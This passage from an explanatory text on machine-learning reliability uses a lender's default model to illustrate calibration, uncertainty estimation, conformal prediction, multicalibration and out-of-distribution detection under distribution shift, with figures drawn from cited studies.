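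As with ADeLe, ratings carried over better than text embeddings. Adding embeddings to the ratings slightly improved predictions for new problems on three of the four benchmarks, but lowered AUC by about 0.02 on both withheld benchmarks. Some of the method's features come from the problem's reference solution and tests, which someone with a new coding job wouldn't have. The method also can't predict results for a language model or scaffold missing from its training data. And two withheld benchmarks are a very small sample. Even if the method had worked well on both, the upper bound on its chance of failing on the next would still be 78%.

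### How the choice of groups decides how new they are

The two withheld rows in the ADeLe table use the same items and language models, but their results differ because a benchmark is a larger group than a task. Withholding MMLU-Pro's physics questions can leave questions in the same format from the benchmark's other 13 subjects in training. Withholding a whole benchmark can still leave similar ones in training, because the 20 benchmarks come from only nine source papers, and one paper on reasoning about time supplied six. Withholding a whole source paper would be a harder test, and nine is a more realistic count of independent groups than 20. If an assessor passed on every group, the upper bound on its chance of failing on a new one would be 14% with 20 groups and 28% with nine.

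All 20 withheld groups are also benchmarks with objective answers that software can check. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues excluded tasks that required long passages or had several valid answers, and removed many items that seemed ambiguous or were hard to grade. So none of the withheld groups resembles a job such as negotiating with a supplier.

The lender has the same choice. If its 12 regions belong to four countries, withholding one region leaves other regions of the same country in the training data, with the same laws and many of the same employers. That is a fair test for a new branch in one of those countries. For a fifth country, the lender should withhold whole countries, but passing on all four would give an upper bound of 53%. Larger groups usually make the test more realistic for a distant setting but leave fewer results to support the claim.

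Before choosing which group to withhold, the lender can use adversarial validation or the density check to compare the new region's applications with its existing ones, and to compare each region or country it might withhold with the rest of its data. If the new region differs from the existing data much more than any withheld group did, the test was too easy.

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) extend ADeLe's rating method to office work. They consider it highly likely that an AI system in use will meet combinations of demands that its tests never included. They asked 410 employees which abilities their work needs and compared the answers with the measured abilities of six AI systems. The resulting scores reflect how well a system does on the abilities that matter most for a task, but not whether it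 is good enough to do the task. They therefore recommend using the scores to choose where to run a pilot, not to replace one.

A pilot can be small. At an error rate of about 8%, the lender could measure the model's error in the 13th region to within about 4.6 points by making 135 loans there, the same margin it got from 60,000 loans in the other 12. It would have to wait 12 months for the outcomes.

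## Calibrated probabilities and prediction intervals

While the lender waits for outcomes from a 13th region, it has to decide on each application using the model's probability of default. The lender can't tell from an error rate whether that probability is about right, so it has to check the probability separately.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertainty" can refer to three different quantities, and the lender reduces each in a different way.

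| Kind of uncertainty | For the lender | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about a score | The error rate is 8%, give or take 0.5 points | More test loans |
| Noise in outcomes | Of two borrowers with identical applications, one loses her job and defaults | Nothing, as long as the lender records the same facts |
| The model's ignorance | The training data contain only three loans to beekeepers | Usually, more training loans of that kind |

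Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in outcomes, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A 20% probability of default could be based on thousands of similar loans or on three. The noise is the same in both cases, but the lender has much more reason to trust the forecast based on thousands.

*JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can reduce the noise. If the lender started recording each applicant's employer, for example, it could predict some of the job losses that now look random.

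More data of the same kind doesn't always reduce ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that a single observation collected in one way can remove ignorance that no amount of data collected in another way would. Similarly, a lender might learn nothing about how declined applicants would have repaid from a million more loans to approved borrowers, but it would learn this by lending to a few hundred of the applicants it would normally decline.

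### Estimating ignorance from disagreement

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their predictions usually agree on cases that resemble the training data and may differ on others, so developers use the amount of disagreement to estimate the uncertainty that comes from a lack of similar training data.

Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution over the model's possible parameters and update it using the data. The spread of forecasts across the parameters that remain plausible measures uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Suppose 2 of 10 borrowers defaulted in one region and 200 of 1,000 in another. If the lender initially treats every default rate as equally likely, the standard deviation of its updated estimate is 12 percentage points in the first region and 1.3 in the second. Neural networks are too large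 for this calculation to be done exactly. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, note that developers therefore use approximations, which are not guaranteed to be accurate.

Both approaches divide the variance of an outcome y into two parts. If θ stands for one model in the ensemble, or one set of plausible parameters, then

Var(y | x) = average over θ of Var(y | x, θ) + variance over θ of E[y | x, θ].

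The first part estimates noise and the second estimates ignorance. Suppose five models give an applicant default probabilities of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. The average is 20%, so the total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Noise accounts for 0.155 of this. Disagreement between the models accounts for the other 0.005, which is a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in the predicted probability.

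Disagreement among models is only a proxy for ignorance, because all the models can give the same wrong answer. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, identify two things it misses: shared bias and variation in the data. If every model is built on the assumption that risk falls steadily as income rises, but risk actually rises again among the highest earners, the models will agree and be wrong. Similarly, networks trained on the same 40,000 loans all learn the same chance patterns in that sample, and a different 40,000 loans would have changed all of their forecasts.

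Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated both problems on an artificial curve. In one part of its range, the curve rose and fell rapidly with almost no noise. An ensemble of 10 networks smoothed over these movements, so its forecasts there were wrong, yet its estimate of ignorance stayed low and its estimate of noise was too high. When the researchers trained 10 networks on each of 20 datasets, the forecasts varied more than they had within the single ensemble. Training each network on a different resample of one dataset still underestimated this variation. They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, for example on held-out data.

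Even the division between noise and ignorance is unreliable in practice. According to *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), estimates of noise detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of ignorance do. More data might therefore still help a lender whose model gives a high noise estimate.

### Calibration error

Whatever method produces the probabilities, the lender can compare them with outcomes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

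P(prediction is correct | confidence is p) = p.

Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. If the model assigns a loan a 10% probability of default, it predicts repayment with 90% confidence.

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the lender sorts its held-out predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin, it takes the absolute difference between the share of correct predictions and the average confidence. It then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

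ECE = Σ (n_m/n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions at 0.90 confidence, of which 84% are correct, and 400 at 0.60, of which 61% are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.04.

Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.014 on average for these 1,000 predictions, by chance alone. The 6-point difference is nearly five standard errors, so it is almost certainly real, but the 1-point difference is less than half a standard error and could easily be due to chance.

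ECE can also be low when errors cancel within a bin. If 300 of the 600 predictions were for salaried borrowers, with 94% correct, and 300 were for the self-employed, with 74% correct, accuracy in the bin would still be 84%.

### Sharpness and the Brier score

If 20% of loans default, a model that gives every loan a 20% probability of default is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between applicants. Useful forecasts must also be sharp, meaning that their probabilities spread away from the average towards 0 and 100%.

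The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between each forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score for a forecast of p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

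The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. The table compares three models on a set of loans, half with a 5% chance of default and half with a 35% chance.

| Forecasts for the two halves | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0 | 0.160 |
| 5% and 35% | 0 | 0.138 |
| 1% and 50% | 0.095 | 0.150 |

The third model is overconfident, but it still beats predicting the base rate for every loan because it separates safe loans from risky ones. A lender that chose by ECE alone would pick the base-rate prediction because its ECE is lower.

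The 1,000 predictions in the earlier example have a Brier score of 0.178, and recalibrating them perfectly would lower it only to 0.176. The rest of the score comes from uncertainty that the forecasts don't resolve. But recalibration can still matter a lot for loan pricing. If the 600 confident predictions were all for repayment, 16% of those borrowers defaulted instead of the expected 10%, and an interest rate set for 10% would be too low.

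### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence using a single number, T. For a yes-or-no outcome, the lender converts each probability p into log odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by T, and converts the result back:

new probability = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)).

A T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves it away. The lender picks the T that gives the lowest average log loss on validation data, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. Dividing by T doesn't change which answer has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. With two possible answers, the ranking of loans by risk stays the same too.

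For the 1,000 predictions above, the best T is about 1.30. It changes a confidence of 0.90 to 0.844 and one of 0.60 to 0.577, and lowers the ECE from 0.040 to about 0.015. Calibration gets slightly worse for the less confident predictions, because their confidence was already a little low and a single T can't correct both groups.

Guo and colleagues tested this on image and text classifiers. They also tried matrix scaling, a more flexible method that has over 10,000 numbers to fit when there are 100 possible answers. The table gives the ECE in percent.

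| Dataset | Before | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 16.5 | 1.3 | 25.5 |
| 20 News (news articles by topic) | 8.0 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Reuters (news articles by topic) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

The CIFAR-100 results are for a 110-layer network. Matrix scaling overfitted the 5,000 validation images, which made the network's calibration worse. These networks are from 2017, so the results show how well the correction can work but don't measure the calibration of current models.

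Guo and colleagues found that larger networks tended to be more overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still lower the log loss on those images by raising the network's confidence. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on the test images rose.

Guo and colleagues assume that the validation and test data come from the same distribution. A temperature T fitted to 2022 loans corrects the model's overconfidence on loans from that year, but may not correct it on later loans. It also can't make the correction that Shoeibi and colleagues applied to the LendingClub loans, which multiplied every loan's odds by the same factor. For that, the lender needs Platt scaling, which replaces the logit z with az + b and fits both a and b.

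### Split conformal prediction

A lender forecasting an amount, such as how much a defaulter will eventually repay, needs a range instead of a single probability. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes split conformal prediction, which can add a range to any model's forecasts.

1. The lender trains the model on some of its defaulted loans and sets aside n others for calibration.
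2. For each calibration loan, it calculates a score, here the absolute difference between the actual and predicted repayment.
3. It chooses a miss rate α, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this score q.
4. For a new loan, it reports the prediction plus or minus q.

With 999 scores and α of 0.1, the rank is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so q is the 900th smallest score. If q is $1,400 and the model predicts a repayment of $3,000, the range is $1,600 to $4,400.

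The same method works for labels. The score is then 1 minus the probability the model gave the true label, and the prediction set contains every label with a score of at most q. If q is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. A loan with a 20% probability of default gets the set {repay, default}, and a loan with a 5% probability gets {repay}.

To see why the coverage is 90%, imagine adding the new loan's score to the 999 calibration scores. The range contains the true repayment exactly when the new score is no larger than q, which means that it is among the 900 smallest of the 1,000 scores. The lender fixed the model before looking at any of these loans and calculates every score in the same way. If the 1,000 loans are exchangeable, their scores are therefore exchangeable too. Without ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000,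 so the chance that it ranks 900th or lower is 900/1,000. In general,

P(the range contains the true value) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Ties can only raise the coverage.

Exchangeability makes every rank equally likely. It gives the new case "no special status" among the calibration cases, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains. According to *Robust Validation* (2020), the guarantee fails even if only the distribution of the features changes. If defaulters repay less predictably in a recession, new scores will tend to rank near the top, and the ranges will contain the true repayment less than 90% of the time.

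The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate. A model that predicted a repayment of $0 for everyone would also get 90% coverage, but its ranges would be too wide to be useful.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new loans. Once the lender has its 999 scores, the true coverage is fixed and could be slightly above or below 90%. Across samples of this size, coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 900 and 100. Its standard deviation is 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3 points for samples of 99 scores. With fewer than nine scores, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the range is infinite.

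### Coverage for groups and individuals

Average coverage can be high even when coverage for one group is poor. If the ranges contain the true repayment for 95% of salaried borrowers but only 70% of the self-employed, who make up a fifth of all borrowers, average coverage is still 90%. Barber and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a doctor's ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but never for those under 25.

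Group-wise coverage fixes this for groups the lender chooses in advance. The lender calculates a separate q for each group, using only that group's calibration loans. The self-employed then get wider ranges and salaried borrowers get narrower ones. The rank argument applies within each group, but each q depends on fewer scores. When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues calculate a q for every group a person belongs to and use the largest.

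Ideally, each borrower's range would have a 90% chance of containing the true outcome, given that borrower's features. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution when the features are continuous, because any method that does must produce ranges with infinite average length. Probably no past borrower had exactly the same income, debts and history as the new one, so unless we assume that similar borrowers behave similarly, the outcomes for that combination could be anything.

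Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve, such as 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of the population. One crude method is to use ranges that miss for at most 0.5% of the whole population. Even if all the misses fall in one group of 10%, they affect at most 0.5/10 = 5% of that group. But these 99.5% ranges are usually much wider than 95% ranges, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method that works for every distribution can do essentially better.

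A narrower collection of groups avoids this problem. Whether a collection is narrow enough depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of points for which its groups can pick out every possible subset. The VC dimension is infinite for the collection of all groups. For groups of people within some distance of a central point, it is one more than the number of features, or 11 for a lender with 10 features. Barber and colleagues showed that their method's ranges can be close to the best of their type if the VC dimension is small compared with the number of calibration cases in the smallest group. The lender therefore has to decide which groups matter or make assumptions about its data.

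### Multicalibration and new populations

Multicalibration applies a similar idea to probabilities by requiring forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration and showed that developers can achieve it efficiently when the groups are large. The usual algorithm searches labelled data for a group whose forecasts are too high or too low, adjusts them, and repeats until it finds no more such groups.

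Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, showed that the same property can carry an estimate to a new population. Suppose the lender wants to know the average default rate among new applicants, whose features it has but whose outcomes it doesn't. It can average the model's forecasts f(x) over them. Let P be the old population, Q the new one, and w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) the importance weight from the first section. If P(y | x) is the same in both, the error in this average is

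E_Q[y − f(x)] = E_P[w(x)(y − f(x))].

The right-hand side involves only old loans. Suppose the lender has adjusted its forecasts until

|E_P[c(x)(y − f(x))]| ≤ α

for every weighting c in some collection. Here α is a small tolerance. If w belongs to the collection, the error in the new population is also at most α. If w is merely close to a member, the limit rises by an amount that depends on the distance between them. The lender can therefore prepare for a whole class of shifts without knowing which one will happen. If its average forecast is right for both salaried and self-employed borrowers, for example, it will be right for any mixture of them.

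This inequality is a weaker condition called multiaccuracy. It requires the average forecast to match the average outcome under each weighting, but not separately at each forecast level.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on two US health surveys that sampled different mixes of people. They used 20,050 adults from the first survey to estimate the share of people in the second who died within 15 years. That share was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second. The table gives the absolute error, in percentage points, of four estimates: the first survey's own rate, that rate after reweighting the first survey to resemble the second, a random forest, and a random forest adjusted for multiaccuracy.

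| Group | True rate (%) | First survey's rate | Reweighted | Random forest | Adjusted random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6 | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Aged 75 and over | 86.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Hispanic | 10.2 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The adjustment reduced the random forest's error in 11 of the 12 sex, age and ethnicity groups, all except people aged 75 and over. Some of the remaining errors are large compared with the true rate. For example, the adjusted model estimated a death rate of 4.0% for people aged 18 to 24, when the true rate was 2.2%.

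The main advantage over reweighting is that one model can serve many new populations. Reweighting needs new weights for each population, while the adjusted model needs only the features of the people in it. Later work extends the approach beyond averages. *HappyMap* (2023) applies it to individual predictions and uncertainty estimates, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which forecasts stay approximately multicalibrated in the new population.

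The choice of weightings matters. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues estimated voter turnout and deliberately exaggerated the differences between two sets of survey respondents. When they adjusted the model using weightings based on decision trees, its error stayed low when a decision tree could describe the shift but was considerable when the shift followed a smooth logistic curve.

The method also can't correct for concept shift, because the derivation assumes that P(y | x) stays the same. In a recession, the forecasts could be right under every weighting of the old loans and still too low for the new ones.

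## Whether uncertainty estimates hold on unfamiliar data

A lender that moves into a 13th region needs its model's confidence to fall whenever accuracy falls. If accuracy there drops from 92% to 80% and average confidence also drops to 80%, the lender can see the problem in the forecasts before any borrower defaults, but it gets no warning if confidence stays at 92%.

### Calibration on distorted data

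Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of how models' confidence changes as test data become less like the training data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), then applied 16 kinds of distortion to the test images, each at five strengths. They also trained a model to predict clicks on online advertisements with data from the company Criteo, and replaced a growing share of the categories in its test data with random ones.

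The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percent. The first number in each cell is the median over the altered versions of the test data, and the second is the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded. Dropout averages repeated predictions from a single network, with parts of it randomly switched off each time. Each ensemble contained 10 networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
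|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7, 28.8 | 10.2, 16.4 | 9.7, 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9, 18.0 | 7.2, 12.9 | 11.3, 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4, 17.4 | 4.3, 10.9 | 8.5, 11.6 |
| Ensemble | 3.7, 11.0 | 3.2, 5.3 | 10.0, 14.1 |

Every method's calibration got worse as the distortion got stronger. Temperature scaling, fitted on ordinary validation data, worked well for mild image distortions but poorly for strong ones. On the advertisements, it was worse than no correction.

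Ensembles did best on the strongly distorted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Averaging the networks' probabilities lowers the ensemble's confidence when they disagree, even if each network's own confidence is high. For example, if three networks give "cat" a probability of 95% and two give "dog" 95%, the average for "cat" is only 59%. On the advertisements, the ensemble ranked clicks better than a single network at most levels of distortion, but its ECE was no better.

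Ovadia and colleagues also tried single networks with twice as many filters, and these were no better calibrated than the smaller ones. This is only a partial check, because an ensemble of 10 networks takes 10 times as much computing to train as one network. For this reason, the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) recommends comparing methods at equal amounts of computing.

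### Whether newer models are better calibrated

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones. The newer models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%. On ImageNet-V2, a second set of photographs collected in the same way, the newer models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points and the older models' rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

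Much of this improvement comes from two errors cancelling. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time but only 77% confident on average, a gap of 9 points. On new data its accuracy falls to 76% and its confidence to 72%. The gap shrinks to 4 points, even though confidence fell only half as much as accuracy. If the developer had first raised the model's confidence to 86% on the old data, the same 5-point fall would leave it at 81% on the new data, which is 5 points too high. The correction would make calibration on the new data slightly worse. Hekler and colleagues saw this with EVA, where temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two strongest levels of distortion. The newer models did make some progress, because their confidence rose less relative to their accuracy than the older models' did.

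*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers under real changes, such as new hospital scanners and new camera locations, instead of artificial distortions. Across eight tasks, classifiers that started from foundation models (large models already trained on broad data) were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch. Combining three classifiers improved calibration in both cases.

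Roschewitz and colleagues also found an easy way to improve single models' calibration on new data. They added pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data used for temperature scaling. About one texture for every 10 ordinary images worked well. The likely reason is that a model can't classify the textures correctly, so the fitted correction lowers its confidence on all images. That would also explain why calibration on familiar data often got worse. With ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse on the new data too.

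The most discouraging results come from satellite images. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise and motion blur to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud. Average ECE was about 4% on clear images, but under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 32% to 82% depending on the encoder. A well-calibrated model would also lose accuracy on an image entirely under cloud, but its confidence would fall too.

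Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles offset this. The ensembles' failure doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because Lehmann and colleagues built each ensemble from five simple classifiers on the same unchanged encoder. Classifiers this simple tend to reach nearly the same solution from any starting point, and they all share the encoder's errors. A Gaussian process, which is designed to be less certain far from its training data, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

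Pretraining didn't guarantee good calibration either. Encoders trained on satellite images became more overconfident than those trained on everyday photographs. Calibration on clear images was also almost useless for choosing an encoder for cloudy ones. The rank correlation between the encoders' ECE on clear images and under medium cloud was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

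### Weighting conformal prediction

Conformal prediction ranges have the same problem. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven datasets, with a target of 95% coverage. In one test they trained models on concrete up to 28 days old and predicted the strength of older concrete. In another they trained on a power plant's cooler hours and predicted its output in the hottest quarter. When the test data came from the same conditions as the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. In the harder tests, the 11 methods that always give a range had average coverage between 40% and 75%.

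Ranges based on decision trees stayed the same width outside the training data, for the same reason that the predictions of Tan's trees couldn't adjust to 10% unemployment. Ranges from Gaussian processes widened, but sometimes they covered every true value only when they were twice as wide as the whole spread of those values. Developers couldn't have identified the best method in advance, because gains from tuning on the old data barely correlated with gains in the harder tests (a rank correlation of 0.04).

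Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the guarantee when only the features' distribution changes. Ordinary conformal prediction counts every calibration score equally. The weighted version gives calibration case i the weight wᵢ = Q(xᵢ)/P(xᵢ), the importance weight from the first section, so cases that are more common in the new data count for more. Its share of the total is

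pᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + w_new),

where w_new is the weight of the new case. Nobody knows the new case's score yet, so the method treats it as infinite. The cutoff q is the smallest score for which the shares of all scores up to q add up to at least 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, this gives the same cutoff as before.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 calibration loans, 800 to salaried borrowers and 200 to the self-employed, and expects an even split next year. As before, each salaried loan gets a weight of 0.625 and each self-employed loan a weight of 2.5. If repayments by the self-employed are harder to predict, the cutoff rises and every range widens.

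The price is a smaller effective sample. A common rule of thumb for its size is

(Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ²,

which here is 1,000²/1,562.5, or 640 loans. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that coverage then varies more from one calibration sample to another. For the lender, the standard deviation of coverage rises from about 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points.

A lender may need much more calibration data if it wants a guarantee that holds for its own calibration sample, not just on average over many samples. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group has a weight of about 21 and everyone else has a weight of about 0.99. Under any bound that scales with the largest weight, the calibration set is effectively 21 times smaller, so 1,000 loans would count as about 48.

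The guarantee also assumes that the lender knows the weights. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes this assumption for covariate shift and describes a similar weighting for label shift. In practice, the lender has to estimate the weights, which it can do by training a classifier to tell old applications from new ones, as in adversarial validation. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an application a probability c of being new, the estimated weight is c/(1 − c).

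Weighting also works only if the old and new data overlap. In the lender's example, the calibration weights add up to 1,000. If a new loan has a weight above about 111, it holds more than 10% of the total weight. The calibration loans then hold less than the 90% needed, so the range becomes infinite. An infinite range is uninformative, but it is the right result when no past loan resembles the new one.

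In tests by Lawal and colleagues, the weighted method gave no answer for 98% of cases on the five datasets where the new data lay entirely outside the old range. Better estimates of the weights wouldn't have solved this, because the method failed to answer just as often with exact weights. The few answers it did give weren't always reliable either. On old concrete, its ranges covered only 67% of the true values.

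Concept shift is harder to notice. One of the other two datasets comes from a low-cost air sensor. The models were trained on readings from before December and tested on winter readings. On any single measurement, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, but cold weather and an ageing sensor had changed what the readings meant. The weights looked reasonable, so the method could give an answer, but reweighting old readings cannot correct for a change in their meaning.

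### Adjusting the error level after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't need to know how the data have changed. It forecasts one case at a time and adjusts the error level after each outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, α_t is the level used for forecast t, and err_t is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ controls how quickly the level changes. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss moves the level from 0.100 to 0.091, so the next range is wider. A hit moves it from 0.100 to 0.101, so nine hits cancel one miss.

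The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T forecasts,

average miss rate = α + (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT).

If the level falls to zero or below, the method gives an infinite range, which can't miss, so the level rises again. With these settings, the level therefore never falls below −0.009. Starting from a level of 0.1, the miss rate over 1,000 forecasts is at most 0.1 + 0.109/10, or about 11.1%. This limit doesn't depend on exchangeability, so it holds even if the data change completely.

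But the guarantee only covers the long-run average. If conditions change abruptly when the level is 0.1, the method could miss 12 times in a row before the range becomes infinite. A larger γ would shorten this run, but the ranges would vary more in width when conditions are stable. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each group separately, so most of the misses could be for self-employed borrowers.

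The method also needs each outcome soon after the forecast. It suits a company predicting tomorrow's electricity demand, but our lender waits 12 months for each outcome. It would have made another 10,000 loans by the time it learned that its ranges were too narrow.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A lender can instead try to detect unusual applications when they arrive and send them to a person. The simplest detector flags cases where the model's confidence is low. This often fails because a classifier has to divide 100% of the probability among the classes it knows. Suppose a model's log odds of repayment rise steadily with income. An applicant with 10 times the income of anyone in the training data would then get a repayment probability near 100%. Ovadia and colleagues gave pictures of letters to networks trained only on handwritten digits, and most methods confidently identified them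 as digits.

Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training data. They might use the distance, in the model's internal representation, to the nearest training case or to the average of each class. An applicant far from the training data then gets a high distance score even if the classifier is confident.

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that is difficult for both kinds of detector. Suppose a model has learned to recognize dogs mostly from pictures of dogs on grass. It may confidently label a cat on grass as a dog because of the background, even though it was never trained on cats, and it may be unsure about a dog on snow. A detector based on confidence would then accept the cat as familiar and flag the dog as unfamiliar.

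Their method, SPROD, splits each class's training images into those that a simple classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. The images it gets wrong often have unusual backgrounds. SPROD calculates an average for each group, reassigns images to the nearest average within their class, and recalculates the averages. It then scores a new image by its distance to the nearest average. Dogs on snow now have their own average, so SPROD is less likely to flag them, and the average for the other dogs depends less on grass. On five datasets with misleading backgrounds or similar cues, SPROD improved AUC by an average of 4.7% over the second-best method.

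Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs wouldn't reliably detect the model's errors. It would flag a beekeeper with a steady income because the model has learned from only three beekeepers, even though the model may handle that applicant well. Missing an error is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. Like adversarial validation, a detector of unusual inputs can't identify concept shift, so it would miss a rise in defaults among applicants who look the same as last year's.

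A lender should therefore test a detector on the decision it will support. The lender can rank the loans in a withheld region by how unusual they are, then check whether the model's error is higher among the most unusual 10% than among the rest. A high AUC for separating old regions from new ones doesn't show whether this is true.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The lender may also want to estimate the model's accuracy across all the new applications. One method, average thresholded confidence, uses old labelled loans to choose a cutoff. If the model is right on 92% of those loans, the lender finds the level that the model's confidence exceeds on 92% of them, say 0.71. If the model's confidence exceeds 0.71 on 86% of the new applications, its estimated accuracy is 86%.

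Another method estimates accuracy from how often models agree. Two models that often disagree can't both be accurate, and across many models, agreement on old and new data often follows the same straight-line relationship as accuracy. The lender can measure, without labels, how agreement changes between old and new applications and assume that accuracy changes in the same way. As with ensembles, this fails if the models share a mistake.

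Garg and colleagues, who proposed the cutoff method in 2022, also showed that no such method can work for every kind of shift. For example, next year's applicants might repay as similar applicants did before, or a wave of closures might make many of them default, with identical applications in both cases. Confidence and agreement would also be identical, so any method that uses only the applications would give the same estimate. The true accuracy would differ, so the estimate would be wrong in at least one case. Every method therefore relies on an assumption about how the features and labels are related in the new data.

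*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how often these assumptions hold in practice. It applied 10 methods to 1,444 trained models and 29 test datasets. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted scores and true accuracies, and called a method effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

| Test data | Confidence cutoff | Model agreement | Effective methods out of 10 |
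|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Objects on new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Animals at new camera locations (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Blond men, in a test of hair colour | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Worst subgroup of chest X-rays | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

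Most methods worked on artificial distortions, which earlier papers had mostly used to test them. The last three rows are subgroups that break a pattern in the training data. For example, most blond people in the hair-colour data are women, so models learn to use sex as a cue and can be confidently wrong about blond men. The correlation for the X-ray models is −0.53, so a hospital that chose between them by their agreement scores would tend to choose the worse ones.

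Some of these failures may have simpler causes. The hair-colour subgroup has only 180 test images, so the models' measured accuracies are noisy. Each subgroup also has only one true label, which violates some methods' assumption that the mix of labels stays the same. One such method had a correlation of −0.96 on the waterbirds. A perfect model would label every picture there "waterbird", and the method would treat this unusual mix as a sign of failure.

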